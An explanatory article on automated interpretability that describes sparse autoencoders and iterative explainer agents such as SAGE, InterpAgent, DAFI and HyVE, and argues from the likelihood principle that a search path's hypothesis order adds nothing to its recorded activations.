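# What an automated explainer's search path can show about the features inside a model

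## Background: units, features and automated explanation

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output. The explainer is the language model that writes the descriptions, or the agent that runs on it. The first explainers wrote each description in a single pass. Later ones propose a hypothesis, test it on new inputs, and keep, revise or drop it. The record of these tests may contain information about the network that the finished description lacks.

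### Neurons, activations and features

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Within a layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that token. A neuron has a separate activation at every position in every text, and researchers say it fires where the activation is above zero.

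To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and look for a pattern in where the neuron fires. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue" and has an activation near zero elsewhere. They also ask for a causal test, in which changing the activation by hand should shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. In this example "blue" is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents internally. "Text in French" could be another. The term is hard to define, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and advised against settling on one too early.

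Interest in such descriptions comes largely from AI safety. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) starts from the concern that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. Barez and colleagues point out a related limit of behavioural testing: a test can show that a model has a capability, but no number of tests can show that it lacks one. A reliable description of every internal part would let people search a model for the parts that matter and then check them. Reading activations by hand is far too slow for this, since even GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons.

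### Polysemanticity and superposition

Many neurons are hard to describe briefly. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and they also found a neuron in their own small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic because they respond to two or more unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Polysemanticity is a property of a single unit, so an observer can in principle establish it by watching that unit alone.

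A layer as a whole is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which it can do by giving the features overlapping directions. For comparison, a flat map has only two dimensions, but forecasters name eight winds on it, and "north-east" overlaps with both "north" and "east". The names cause no confusion as long as one wind blows at a time. Similarly, features in a network can share dimensions if few of them are present at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that they trained on synthetic data. For large language models it is still a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

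A layer in superposition has more features than neurons, so some of its neurons must be polysemantic, meaning that they serve several features, but a polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence that its layer is in superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes layers with fewer features than neurons in which the features do not align with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must distinguish four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln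 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are awkward things to describe, one response is to look for better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the standard form. Let $x$ be the list of activations that the layer produces on one token. The encoder computes

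$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e\big)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_{\text{pre}}$ is an offset that the encoder subtracts from the input, and $b_e$ is a second offset that helps set how easily each entry of $f$ becomes positive. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the direction that latent contributes. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the latents' contributions plus the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$.

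Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latent activations multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more latents to zero but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by making every entry of $f$ tiny and lengthening the columns of $W_d$ to compensate, so researchers usually hold each column at length one. The penalty also tends to shrink activations that should be large, which newer designs avoid. Top-k SAEs keep only the $k$ largest entries and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. According to Barez and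 colleagues, the version with the penalty above now serves mainly as a baseline.

A latent, like a neuron, gives one number per token, so an explainer can study either by the same procedure. The word "unit" covers both. Many papers call the latents themselves "features", but the SAE learns its latents, and they need not match the features the model represents. Latents tend to be easier to describe than neurons. When an annotator on Bricken's team rated units without knowing which kind they were, the median neuron scored 0 on the team's scale and the median sample from a latent scored 12, with anything above 8 counting as quite interpretable. However, Han and colleagues report that many latents respond to several distinct patterns, so coming from an SAE does not guarantee that a latent is monosemantic.

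### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Using a dictionary also introduces a complication called feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary trained on the same layer has several narrow latents where a smaller one had one broad latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" latent that splits into latents for algebra, geometry and so on. Bricken and colleagues, who introduced the term, observed splitting with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64 text, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

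Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B that fires on most words beginning with "s" and looks like a "starts with S" detector, but it does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires there, and its direction also carries some of the "starts with S" information.

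This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with "s", so a dictionary with a separate latent for each feature would have to activate both, which increases the penalty. The SAE can reconstruct the activations equally well with one active latent if the latent for "short" also includes the "starts with s" direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested.

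Splitting and absorption are properties of a learned dictionary. The language model stays the same when researchers change the dictionary's size or the strength of the penalty. This matters when studying latents one at a time, because a latent that fires only on algebra may reflect a distinction that the model itself makes, or it may be narrow mostly because of the dictionary's size.

### One-shot explanation

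Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the method that most later explainers build on. It uses three models. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, is the one being studied. For each of its neurons, the researchers collect the text excerpts that produce the highest activations and show them, with the activation on every token, to the explainer, GPT-4. The explainer writes a short phrase or sentence describing what the neuron responds to. A simulator, also GPT-4, then receives this explanation and some text, without the true activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so a perfect prediction scores 1. This is called one-shot explanation because the explainer works from a fixed set of examples and cannot revise its answer after further tests.

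*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), explains that the team also had a stricter score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the subject model's output changes. This score took too much compute for routine use, so the team used correlation as a proxy.

More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher, but the vast majority scored poorly. Even the high scores deserve some suspicion. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations of 300 neurons from that top group on sentences written or chosen for the purpose. On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of the test cases that fit its explanation, and the explanation fit only half of the cases on which the neuron fired. One neuron labeled "days of the week"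 fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

Huang and colleagues trace the gap to how text was sampled for scoring, which used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake can show up only if a random excerpt contains "2001", which is very unlikely in a large corpus. The explanation can therefore get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

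### Detection and fuzzing scores

Simulation is also slow, because the simulator must make a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with simpler questions. They treat an explanation as a classifier and judge it by how well it separates text that activates the unit from text that does not. For the detection score, a judge model reads the explanation and a set of excerpts, then predicts which excerpts activate the unit. For the fuzzing score, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge predicts whether the unit fires on the marked tokens. Both scores cost at most about a fifth as much as simulation. Fuzzing also had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

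The two scores catch different faults. An explanation that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where much of this work took place, illustrates two possible errors with a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every true case but also many false ones. "Stop after don't" is always right when it applies, but it is too narrow because it misses the cases after "won't". Randomly chosen excerpts seldom contain "stop", so they rarely reveal that the first explanation is too broad. A good test needs someone to devise near misses, such as "stop" after other words.

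Scores that take little compute also made it practical to test explanations on weak activations as well as strong ones, and Paulo and colleagues found a bias in the one-shot method. Explanations based only on top-activating examples were concise and specific, but less accurate on weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues had already found that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who reads only the top examples. A one-shot explainer may therefore describe a unit's strongest feature and miss the others.

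A low score is also hard to interpret, because the explainer may have described a simple unit badly, or the unit may have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that pushes the model to write words about reputation, although the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, while guessing would score about 0.5.

### From a single pass to a search

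One-shot explanation is the older approach, though Bills and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and revising the explanation, which raised the scores. OpenAI described the eventual aim as models that "form, test, and iterate" on hypotheses as a human researcher would. Iterative explainers now use this loop as their main procedure. In one case from Han and colleagues, the existing one-shot label for a latent in the model Qwen3-4B was English negative contractions with "n't". Their agent tested "won't" and "don't", measured no activation on either, and narrowed the label to "can't".

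Besides a description, an explainer of this kind produces a search path, the ordered record of its hypotheses, test inputs, measured activations and verdicts for one unit. The description of the Qwen latent corrects a label that was too broad. The failed tests along the way could have several causes. The latent may be one fragment of a broader latent that split, or more specific latents may have absorbed "won't" and "don't". The latent may also have always been a plain "can't" detector, with the broad label a poor first guess. What can anyone learn about a unit from the series of hypotheses an explainer tries, rejects and accepts?

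## How iterative explainers search and what they record

Iterative explainers differ in how many hypotheses they start with, what they do after a failed test and when they stop. Parts of a search path therefore come from the explainer's design rather than from the unit it studies.

### Several hypotheses at once

SAGE, the agent that Han and colleagues released in November 2025, starts from the same evidence as a one-shot explainer. It takes the ten text segments that activate a latent most strongly from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores activation data and automatic labels for latents. An explainer model lists patterns in the segments and proposes four hypotheses. The prompt specifies that the first is a specific claim, the second is an alternative to it, the third concerns text that might not activate the latent, and the fourth covers some other aspect of the examples. It also instructs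 the model to make narrow claims, such as "English -tion suffixes" instead of "English words", and to focus on patterns that several examples share.

Each hypothesis then goes through its own series of tests. A designer model writes a short text that should activate the latent strongly if the hypothesis is correct, which makes it a positive test. The system runs the text through the language model and the SAE and measures the latent's activation. An analyser model compares the result with the prediction and chooses one of four verdicts:

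- Accept: the text activated the latent strongly, as predicted, and the hypothesis stands.
- Reject: repeated tests gave little activation or kept contradicting the prediction, and the system drops the hypothesis.
- Refine: the result matched the prediction in part, so the system rewrites the hypothesis and writes a new test for it.
- Refute: the result contradicted the prediction, but the system keeps the hypothesis and tries a different text to find out why.

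The name "refuted" is confusing, because a hypothesis with that verdict is kept. The verdict itself still makes sense, because a single failure may come from a flawed test sentence.

After each turn $t$, SAGE adds the results to a growing body of evidence:

$$\mathcal{E}^{(t)} = \mathcal{E}^{(t-1)} \cup \big\{\big(H_i^{(t)}, T_i^{(t)}, a_i^{(t)}\big)\big\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

Here $H_i^{(t)}$ is the wording of hypothesis $i$ at that turn, $T_i^{(t)}$ is its test text, $a_i^{(t)}$ is the measured activation and $n$ is the number of hypotheses. Later tests and revisions draw on this evidence, which is an almost complete search path. It omits the verdicts, but a reader can recover many of them. The verdict was "refine" if the wording of a hypothesis changed between turns, and "refute" if only the test changed.

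The loop ends when the system has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reached a limit on turns. A reviewer model then checks that each hypothesis has had at least two or three tests. It can ask for two or three more tests per hypothesis, using sentences of three to ten words. After three reviews the system has to conclude, even if the evidence is inconclusive, and it writes the final description from the accepted hypotheses.

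One latent in Gemma 2 2B had a one-shot label about multithreading, which means running several parts of a program at the same time. Programmers use "locks" to stop those parts from interfering with each other. In SAGE's tests, the latent activated on locking code in Python, C++ and Java, but stayed at its baseline on the third test, the sentence "He turned the lock on the door". The final description covers the code and includes what the failed tests showed, that ordinary uses of "lock", "unlock" and "Sherlock" do not activate the latent.

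Han and colleagues evaluated SAGE on 120 latents, with GPT-5 in every role. They drew ten latents at random from each of four layers (3, 7, 11 and 23) in each of three models (Qwen3-4B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-OSS-20b). They used two scores to compare SAGE with one-shot labels that GPT-5 wrote through Neuronpedia's procedure. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the description alone, and a sentence succeeds if its peak activation exceeds half of the highest activation in the original ten examples. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score like the one OpenAI used, calculated on held-out texts with high, medium and low activations.

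SAGE had higher generative accuracy than the one-shot labels in all twelve combinations of model and layer, with an average of 0.59 compared with 0.30. The largest relative gain was at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, where SAGE scored 0.67 and the one-shot labels scored 0.12. Predictive accuracy rose much less, from an average of 0.64 to 0.71, with a tie at layer 11 of Qwen3-4B. Each comparison used only ten latents, so the figures for single layers are rough.

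The generative score unsurprisingly improved more, because writing a sentence from a description and checking whether it activates the latent is very close to what SAGE does during its search. The generative score also cannot detect a description that is too narrow. If a latent fired on both "can't" and "won't", a description that mentioned only "can't" could still get a perfect score. The predictive score can detect this mistake, so its smaller gain is the better guide to how much the search improves a description overall.

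The number of starting hypotheses had a small effect on predictive accuracy. Han and colleagues tried five, ten and fifteen, which gave accuracies of 0.648, 0.664 and 0.667. The additional hypotheses were often redundant. Han and colleagues describe ten as the default in this experiment, but their main set-up and published prompt both specify four. Anyone comparing SAGE paths would need to check which setting produced them.

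### Ranking hypotheses and revising the best

SAGE judges each hypothesis separately. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that makes hypotheses compete. One part looks for latents related to a subject the user names, and another explains them. The second part can start from the user's hypothesis, an existing label, or a description it writes from top-activating examples.

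For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls that should not, then measures the latent's activation on all 24. The controls give the agent a regular chance to discover that a hypothesis is too broad.

Seven metrics then score the hypothesis. Two use the measured activations directly. A t-test gives the probability of seeing a difference this large between the prompts and the controls by chance, and Cohen's $d$ gives the size of the difference in units of the standard deviation. The other five depend on the hypothesis's wording. Detection and fuzzing are adapted from the scores that Paulo and colleagues introduced. A language model also rates how well the hypothesis fits activating texts compared with non-activating ones and, separately, how well it fits the top examples. The last metric compares numerical representations of the hypothesis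 and the texts to measure how similar they are in meaning.

InterpAgent's version of fuzzing gives even a correct hypothesis a low score if the highlighting misses the tokens that matter. It highlights one or two random tokens in a text that activates the latent, and the score is the share of cases in which the judge agrees that those tokens caused the activation.

To combine the metrics, the agent ranks the hypotheses on each one and averages the ranks:

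$$\bar r(h) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m(h)$$

Here $r_m(h)$ is the rank of hypothesis $h$ on metric $m$, with 1 the best, and $M$ is 7. The agent also filters out any hypothesis that another one dominates by being at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Averaging ranks avoids putting a p-value and a judge's rating on the same scale, but it ignores the size of the differences, so a tiny lead on one metric counts as much as a huge lead on another.

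The agent then revises its hypothesis to improve the metrics on which the leading one did worst. Poor detection suggests that the hypothesis is too broad, and poor fuzzing suggests that it relies on incidental cues. If the activations on prompts and controls are hard to tell apart, the hypothesis does not predict activation reliably. Each revision must differ from earlier attempts in meaning and structure. This instruction helps the search escape a bad first guess, but it makes the path harder to interpret. When the agent moves from one subject to another, the latent may respond to both, or the agent may only be following the instruction.

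Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a search with a fixed budget, for example five iterations, that ends early if the top hypothesis stays the same over consecutive iterations, its average rank improves by less than 0.5, and new controls reveal no further counterexamples. By default, the system prompt they publish instead allows three iterations and stops the search once test accuracy reaches 0.80 and the agent's confidence reaches 0.85. The search path for the same latent can therefore differ in length under the two rules. The second can stop at a hypothesis that one more revision would have changed, while the first continues until the search settles or uses up its budget.

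In one such path, for a latent in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, the one-shot label was expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting. The agent's first revision added informal French, which the label had missed, and the next three revisions kept it. The second revision ranked best, with an average rank of 1.92, and the one-shot label ranked worst, with 4.07.

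The four revisions are nearly paraphrases of each other, despite the instruction to be diverse. Their values of Cohen's $d$ were, in order, 2.24, 2.53, −0.72 and 1.39. The negative value means that prompts written to fit the third revision activated the latent less than its controls did. The third revision is nearly the same as the first, so a verdict based on 24 prompts can evidently change with almost no change in the hypothesis. The difference probably comes from the particular prompts the agent wrote.

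Revised hypotheses outranked the one-shot label for most of the latents that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested. Their agent flags a latent as polysemantic when several distinct hypotheses remain well supported. With GPT-4o mini, one search took 13 calls to the language model and about 17,000 tokens, compared with one call and 727 tokens for a one-shot label. The searches cost about $6 per thousand latents, which is cheap enough to collect search paths in large numbers.

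### Testing what a unit does to the output

SAGE and InterpAgent mainly test what activates a latent. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents an agent called DAFI that also tests what the latent does to the model's output. DAFI maintains three linked hypotheses about which text activates the latent, which words become more likely when the agent amplifies it, and how the two are connected. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 2B responds to "tourism", and amplifying it promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A search path that recorded only activations would miss this effect on the output.

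Each hypothesis has its own pass mark. For the input hypothesis, the agent writes prompts that should activate the latent and near misses that should not, and at least 80% of each group must behave as predicted. If one hypothesis fails, the agent repairs it and reuses the evidence for the others. If the repair doesn't help, the agent tries another kind or stops. It has at most ten rounds and returns all three hypotheses from its best round. The agent averaged 2.92 rounds across 250 latents. It needed two rounds or fewer for 145 of them and reached the limit for eight.

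Liu and colleagues also ran SAGE on 100 latents and scored its descriptions the same way. 84.6% of the prompts that should have activated the latents did so, but only 72.8% of the near misses left them inactive. DAFI scored 91.6% and 91.2%, though it had an advantage because its search targets exactly these two measures. Still, SAGE's lower score on near misses is what one would expect from a search that relies mainly on positive tests.

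DAFI can also collect evidence without first forming a hypothesis. It places every token in the model's vocabulary, about 256,000, into a short template and records which ones activate the latent. For one latent, a template with no words before the token produced no activation. When the agent put "Despite" first, 39 tokens activated the latent, including "soundness" and "flawless". The agent still has to choose the template, but its guesses about the subject do not restrict which tokens it tries, so a scan in the search path is a different kind of entry from a sentence written to confirm a hypothesis.

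DAFI also differs in that it learns from one latent to the next. It saves successful repairs as "skills" and distils recurring ones into general advice for later searches. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on a fixed set of 50 other latents. Before the agent had any skills, all three hypotheses passed for 58% of them. After it had worked through 120 latents, this rose to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.00 to 2.42. The length of a DAFI path therefore depends partly on when the agent studied the latent.

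### Learning from refuted hypotheses

Search paths apply to circuits as well as to neurons and latents. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a task. These components include attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the blocks of neurons between those heads. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, an agent built to explain circuits.

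HyVE studies one component at a time and considers one hypothesis at a time. It first writes and runs code to observe the component, for example by recording which tokens an attention head attends to. Then it proposes a role for the component and tests the proposal by intervening in the model. It may remove the component's output or replace it with the output from a different input. The verdict is either "support" or "refute", and for a refuted hypothesis the agent must state which claim the result contradicts. The prompt for the next hypothesis includes the refuted ones and an instruction to address why they failed. The circuit-explaining agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) instead states three to five hypotheses in every iteration before it chooses its experiments.

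In one of HyVE's search paths, the agent studied a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. It observed that one attention head attended mostly to the third number, and proposed that this head was the main route by which the number reached the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. If so, removing the head should have reduced accuracy, but it did not. The agent then hypothesized that the head is a backup that matters only when two other heads carrying the same number are missing. Removing all three heads reduced accuracy significantly, and the agent accepted this hypothesis.

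Khan and colleagues had worked out the head's role themselves for comparison. When they suppressed the other two heads, the model answered 41.4% of the problems correctly, and removing this head as well reduced that to 12.1%. The first refutation therefore occurred because several heads in the model do the same job.

Refutations can also have causes outside the model. HyVE's prompt includes the instruction "If the result is ambiguous, prefer refute", so a refuted hypothesis may be one that the experiment failed to settle. The experiment may also fail to run. Of the four language models that Khan and colleagues tried, annotators rated GPT-5.4's plans for testing hypotheses the soundest, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. It left more components unresolved than either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A long search path from GPT-5.4 may therefore be due more to faulty code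 than to a complicated component.

The HyVE agent gets five attempts at running code in each stage and three hypotheses per component. If it finds support for none of the three, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. A finished explanation can therefore be a hypothesis that the agent's own test refuted, and only the search path shows this.

### What a search path contains

All four systems record their hypotheses, tests and results. SAGE and HyVE give each hypothesis a verdict, while InterpAgent and DAFI give it a set of scores. InterpAgent also saves a critic model's comments on each hypothesis, and HyVE saves a short explanation of each verdict. These comments and explanations are easy to read, but they are less direct evidence than the measurements because they are a language model's interpretation of the results.

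The table compares what each system records and drops, along with the choices that constrain its path before the search begins.

| System | What it logs | What it drops | What is fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Hypotheses, test texts, activations and the status of each hypothesis | Rejected hypotheses, when it writes the final description | Four starting hypotheses with set roles; tests end when every hypothesis has a final verdict or turns run out; at most three reviews |
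| InterpAgent | All hypotheses, test results, criticism and rankings | Latents that do not fit the user's subjects, before the search starts | Revisions must differ from earlier ones; three to five iterations; stops when the ranking settles or scores pass a threshold |
| DAFI | Three hypotheses and their scores for each round; scans and interventions | All but the best round, when it reports its result | One set of three hypotheses; a new kind of repair after a failure, or a stop; ten rounds; stops when all three pass |
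| HyVE | Observations, hypotheses, experiments, verdicts and reasons | Refuted hypotheses, when it assigns the component's final role, unless the last one is all it has | One hypothesis at a time; each must address earlier failures; three hypotheses; stops at the first supported one |

Simple counts of hypotheses are poor evidence about a unit. With the standard settings, SAGE starts with four hypotheses whether the latent responds to one feature or several. A HyVE path contains at most one supported hypothesis, because the search ends as soon as it finds one. If a component had two roles, HyVE could describe both only by putting them in the same hypothesis.

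The limits on iterations also hide differences between the hardest cases. DAFI used all ten rounds on eight latents, but the count does not show whether an eleventh round would have been enough or whether no short description exists. Before InterpAgent starts a search, a judge model checks whether the latent relates to any of the subjects under study, and the agent abandons the latent if it does not. A latent with a confusing mixture of top examples seems more likely to fail this check than one with a clear theme. If so, a set of InterpAgent paths would underrepresent the polysemantic latents that a researcher might hope to find there.

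## What the order of hypotheses adds to the measurements

Statisticians who study clinical trials and other experiments where early results decide what happens next have found that, if the record is complete, only the tests and their results matter, whatever the reasons for choosing each test. By the same reasoning, the order of hypotheses in a search path adds nothing to a complete record of the measurements. The order may still look like a better guide to a unit than the number of hypotheses. For example, an agent that starts with "all locks", fails on a door and settles on "locks in code" seems to have found the limits of what the latent responds to, but the evidence for those limits is in the test results. This conclusion comes from probability theory, not from experiments on explainers, and it holds under conditions that real search paths often break.

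### Why the searcher's choices cancel

Let $\theta$ stand for a structure that the unit might have, such as "responds only to locks in code". At step $t$ the explainer chooses a test input $q_t$ and the system measures an activation $a_t$. Let $h_{t-1}$ be everything in the log before that step. The probability that the explainer chooses this test, given the log so far, is $\pi(q_t \mid h_{t-1})$. The probability of the measured activation, if the unit has structure $\theta$, is $p(a_t \mid q_t, \theta)$. The probability of a path with $T$ tests is the product of both terms over all the steps:

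$$P(\text{path} \mid \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(q_t \mid h_{t-1})\, p(a_t \mid q_t, \theta)$$

The probability $p(a_t \mid q_t, \theta)$ describes how sure an observer can be about a latent's activation on one sentence when they know only what kind of latent it is. It does not describe chance inside the network, because the activation on a given text is fixed. A latent for all locks should fire on a sentence about a door lock, but it might not, for example because a more specific latent has absorbed that case.

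To compare two structures, divide one probability by the other. The explainer chooses its tests from the log and has no other access to $\theta$, so each $\pi$ term has the same value above and below the line:

$$\frac{P(\text{path} \mid \theta_1)}{P(\text{path} \mid \theta_2)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(a_t \mid q_t, \theta_1)}{p(a_t \mid q_t, \theta_2)}$$

Only the likelihood ratios of the activations remain. Hedman (2026) writes the probability of an adaptive experiment in the same form in *MD-BED*, a paper about experiments shared between several laboratories or robots, and points out that the choice terms cancel. They cancel whether the choices follow a fixed rule or involve chance, which matters because a language model may pick different tests from one run to the next.

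Hypotheses and verdicts cancel for the same reason. A language model writes them after reading the log, so their probability given the log is the same whichever structure the unit has. Someone who has every test text and activation learns nothing more about the unit from the sequence "refine, refute, accept". The order of the tests doesn't matter either, because multiplying the probabilities of the results gives the same product in any order. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021), which trains a neural network to choose experiments, uses the fact that two histories with the same results in a different order lead to the same beliefs. This assumes that earlier tests don't affect later results, which suits latents well because the model being explained processes each test text separately.

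Verdicts can also contain less information than the measurements, because explainers misread their own results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the latent that best represents a given concept among 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B. For Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 submitted a latent even though it had measured a higher activation on the English translation of a sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose a latent that had fired at 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed this activation as negligible in its report. A reader could correct these mistakes only by seeing the activations.

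### The "lock" latent, step by step

SAGE's path for the "lock" latent in Gemma 2 2B is an example. Suppose the latent is either for locks in code or for locks of every kind. The probabilities below are illustrative, since Han and colleagues did not estimate any.

| Test text | Result | Probability if code locks only | Probability if all locks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code with a lock | Fires | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
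| C++ code with a lock | Fires | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Java code with a lock | Fires | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| "He turned the lock on the door" | Silent | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 |

The product of the ratios is 4.75, which comes entirely from the door test. Starting from even odds, this gives the narrow reading a probability of about 83%. The three successful tests on code show that the latent responds to code locks, but they have a ratio of 1, so neither they nor more tests like them can separate the two readings.

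An explainer could work this out before running the test. Hedman gives the standard measure, the expected information gain of a test $q$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(a \mid q, \theta)}{p(a \mid q)}\right]$$

Here $p(a \mid q)$ is the probability of the activation averaged over the candidate structures, and the expectation is over both the structures and the possible results. With even odds and logarithms to base 2, the sentence about the door has an expected gain of 0.48 bits, where one bit would settle the question, and another piece of code with a lock in it has an expected gain of zero.

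The agents that Tan and colleagues studied sometimes found informative tests. Claude Opus 5, looking for a latent for cats, found a candidate that fired at 32.92 on sentences about real cats. A detector for the animal and a detector for the letters "cat" would both fire on those sentences. The agent then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.54, and rejected the candidate.

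The explainer's current hypothesis determines whether a test counts as positive, but it doesn't affect the likelihood ratio. The door sentence is a positive test of "all locks" and a negative test of "code locks only", and the ratio is 4.75 either way. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) explores this difference with a game from a 1960 psychology experiment by Peter Wason, and finds that language models also favour positive tests. Players learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a hidden rule and propose other triples to discover it. In Wason's version the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, which both rules predict, whereas 1, 2, 3 would get a yes only under Wason's rule.

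As Jhaveri and colleagues note, a positive test can still refute a guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess. SAGE corrected the label for negative contractions this way when "won't", a positive test of the broad label, did not activate the latent. In the reverse case, the explainer would start with "can't" as its hypothesis while the latent responds to every contraction with "n't". Each new sentence containing "can't" would activate the latent, and the explainer would accept a description that is too narrow. Positive tests can therefore lead the explainer to narrow a hypothesis, but they give it little reason to widen one.

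An unrelated second meaning is even easier to miss. Han and colleagues list a latent in Qwen3-4B that SAGE described as responding to "amnesty" and to a few words such as "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". A latent for "amnesty" alone would behave identically on every sentence about an amnesty, so successful tests of that hypothesis would not reveal the second meaning, however many were run. Similarly, the door sentence is evidence against the "lock" latent responding to all locks, but neither it nor the code examples could show whether the latent also fires on an unrelated subject such as recipes.

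### Stopping rules and the likelihood principle

An explainer also decides when to stop, as HyVE does at its first supported hypothesis. This does not affect the likelihood ratio, though it can look like a source of bias. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains intuitively that a stopping rule makes some results especially likely to appear in the record, but does so under both hypotheses, so the ratio stays the same. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves a general version and traces the idea to the statistician George Barnard in the late 1940s. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes Leonard Savage, who heard the idea from Barnard in 1952 and thought it "a scandal" that anyone in the profession could propose something so wrong, but later found it hard to believe that anyone resisted it.

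The general claim behind these results is the likelihood principle. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, state it as follows. Let $E$ and $F$ be outcomes of two experiments, possibly with different designs. They are equivalent as evidence about $\theta$ if there is a single constant $c > 0$ such that

$$P_\theta(E) = c \cdot P_\theta(F) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

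If two explainers with different habits run the same tests on the same latent, the probabilities of their paths differ only in the $\pi$ terms, whose ratio is the constant $c$. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf distinguish the likelihood principle from the strong law of likelihood, which holds that the ratio of two hypotheses' likelihoods measures how strongly the data favour one over the other. The likelihood principle is enough to show that the verdicts are redundant. Treating 4.75 as a measure of strength requires either the strong law or Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds between the two readings by 4.75.

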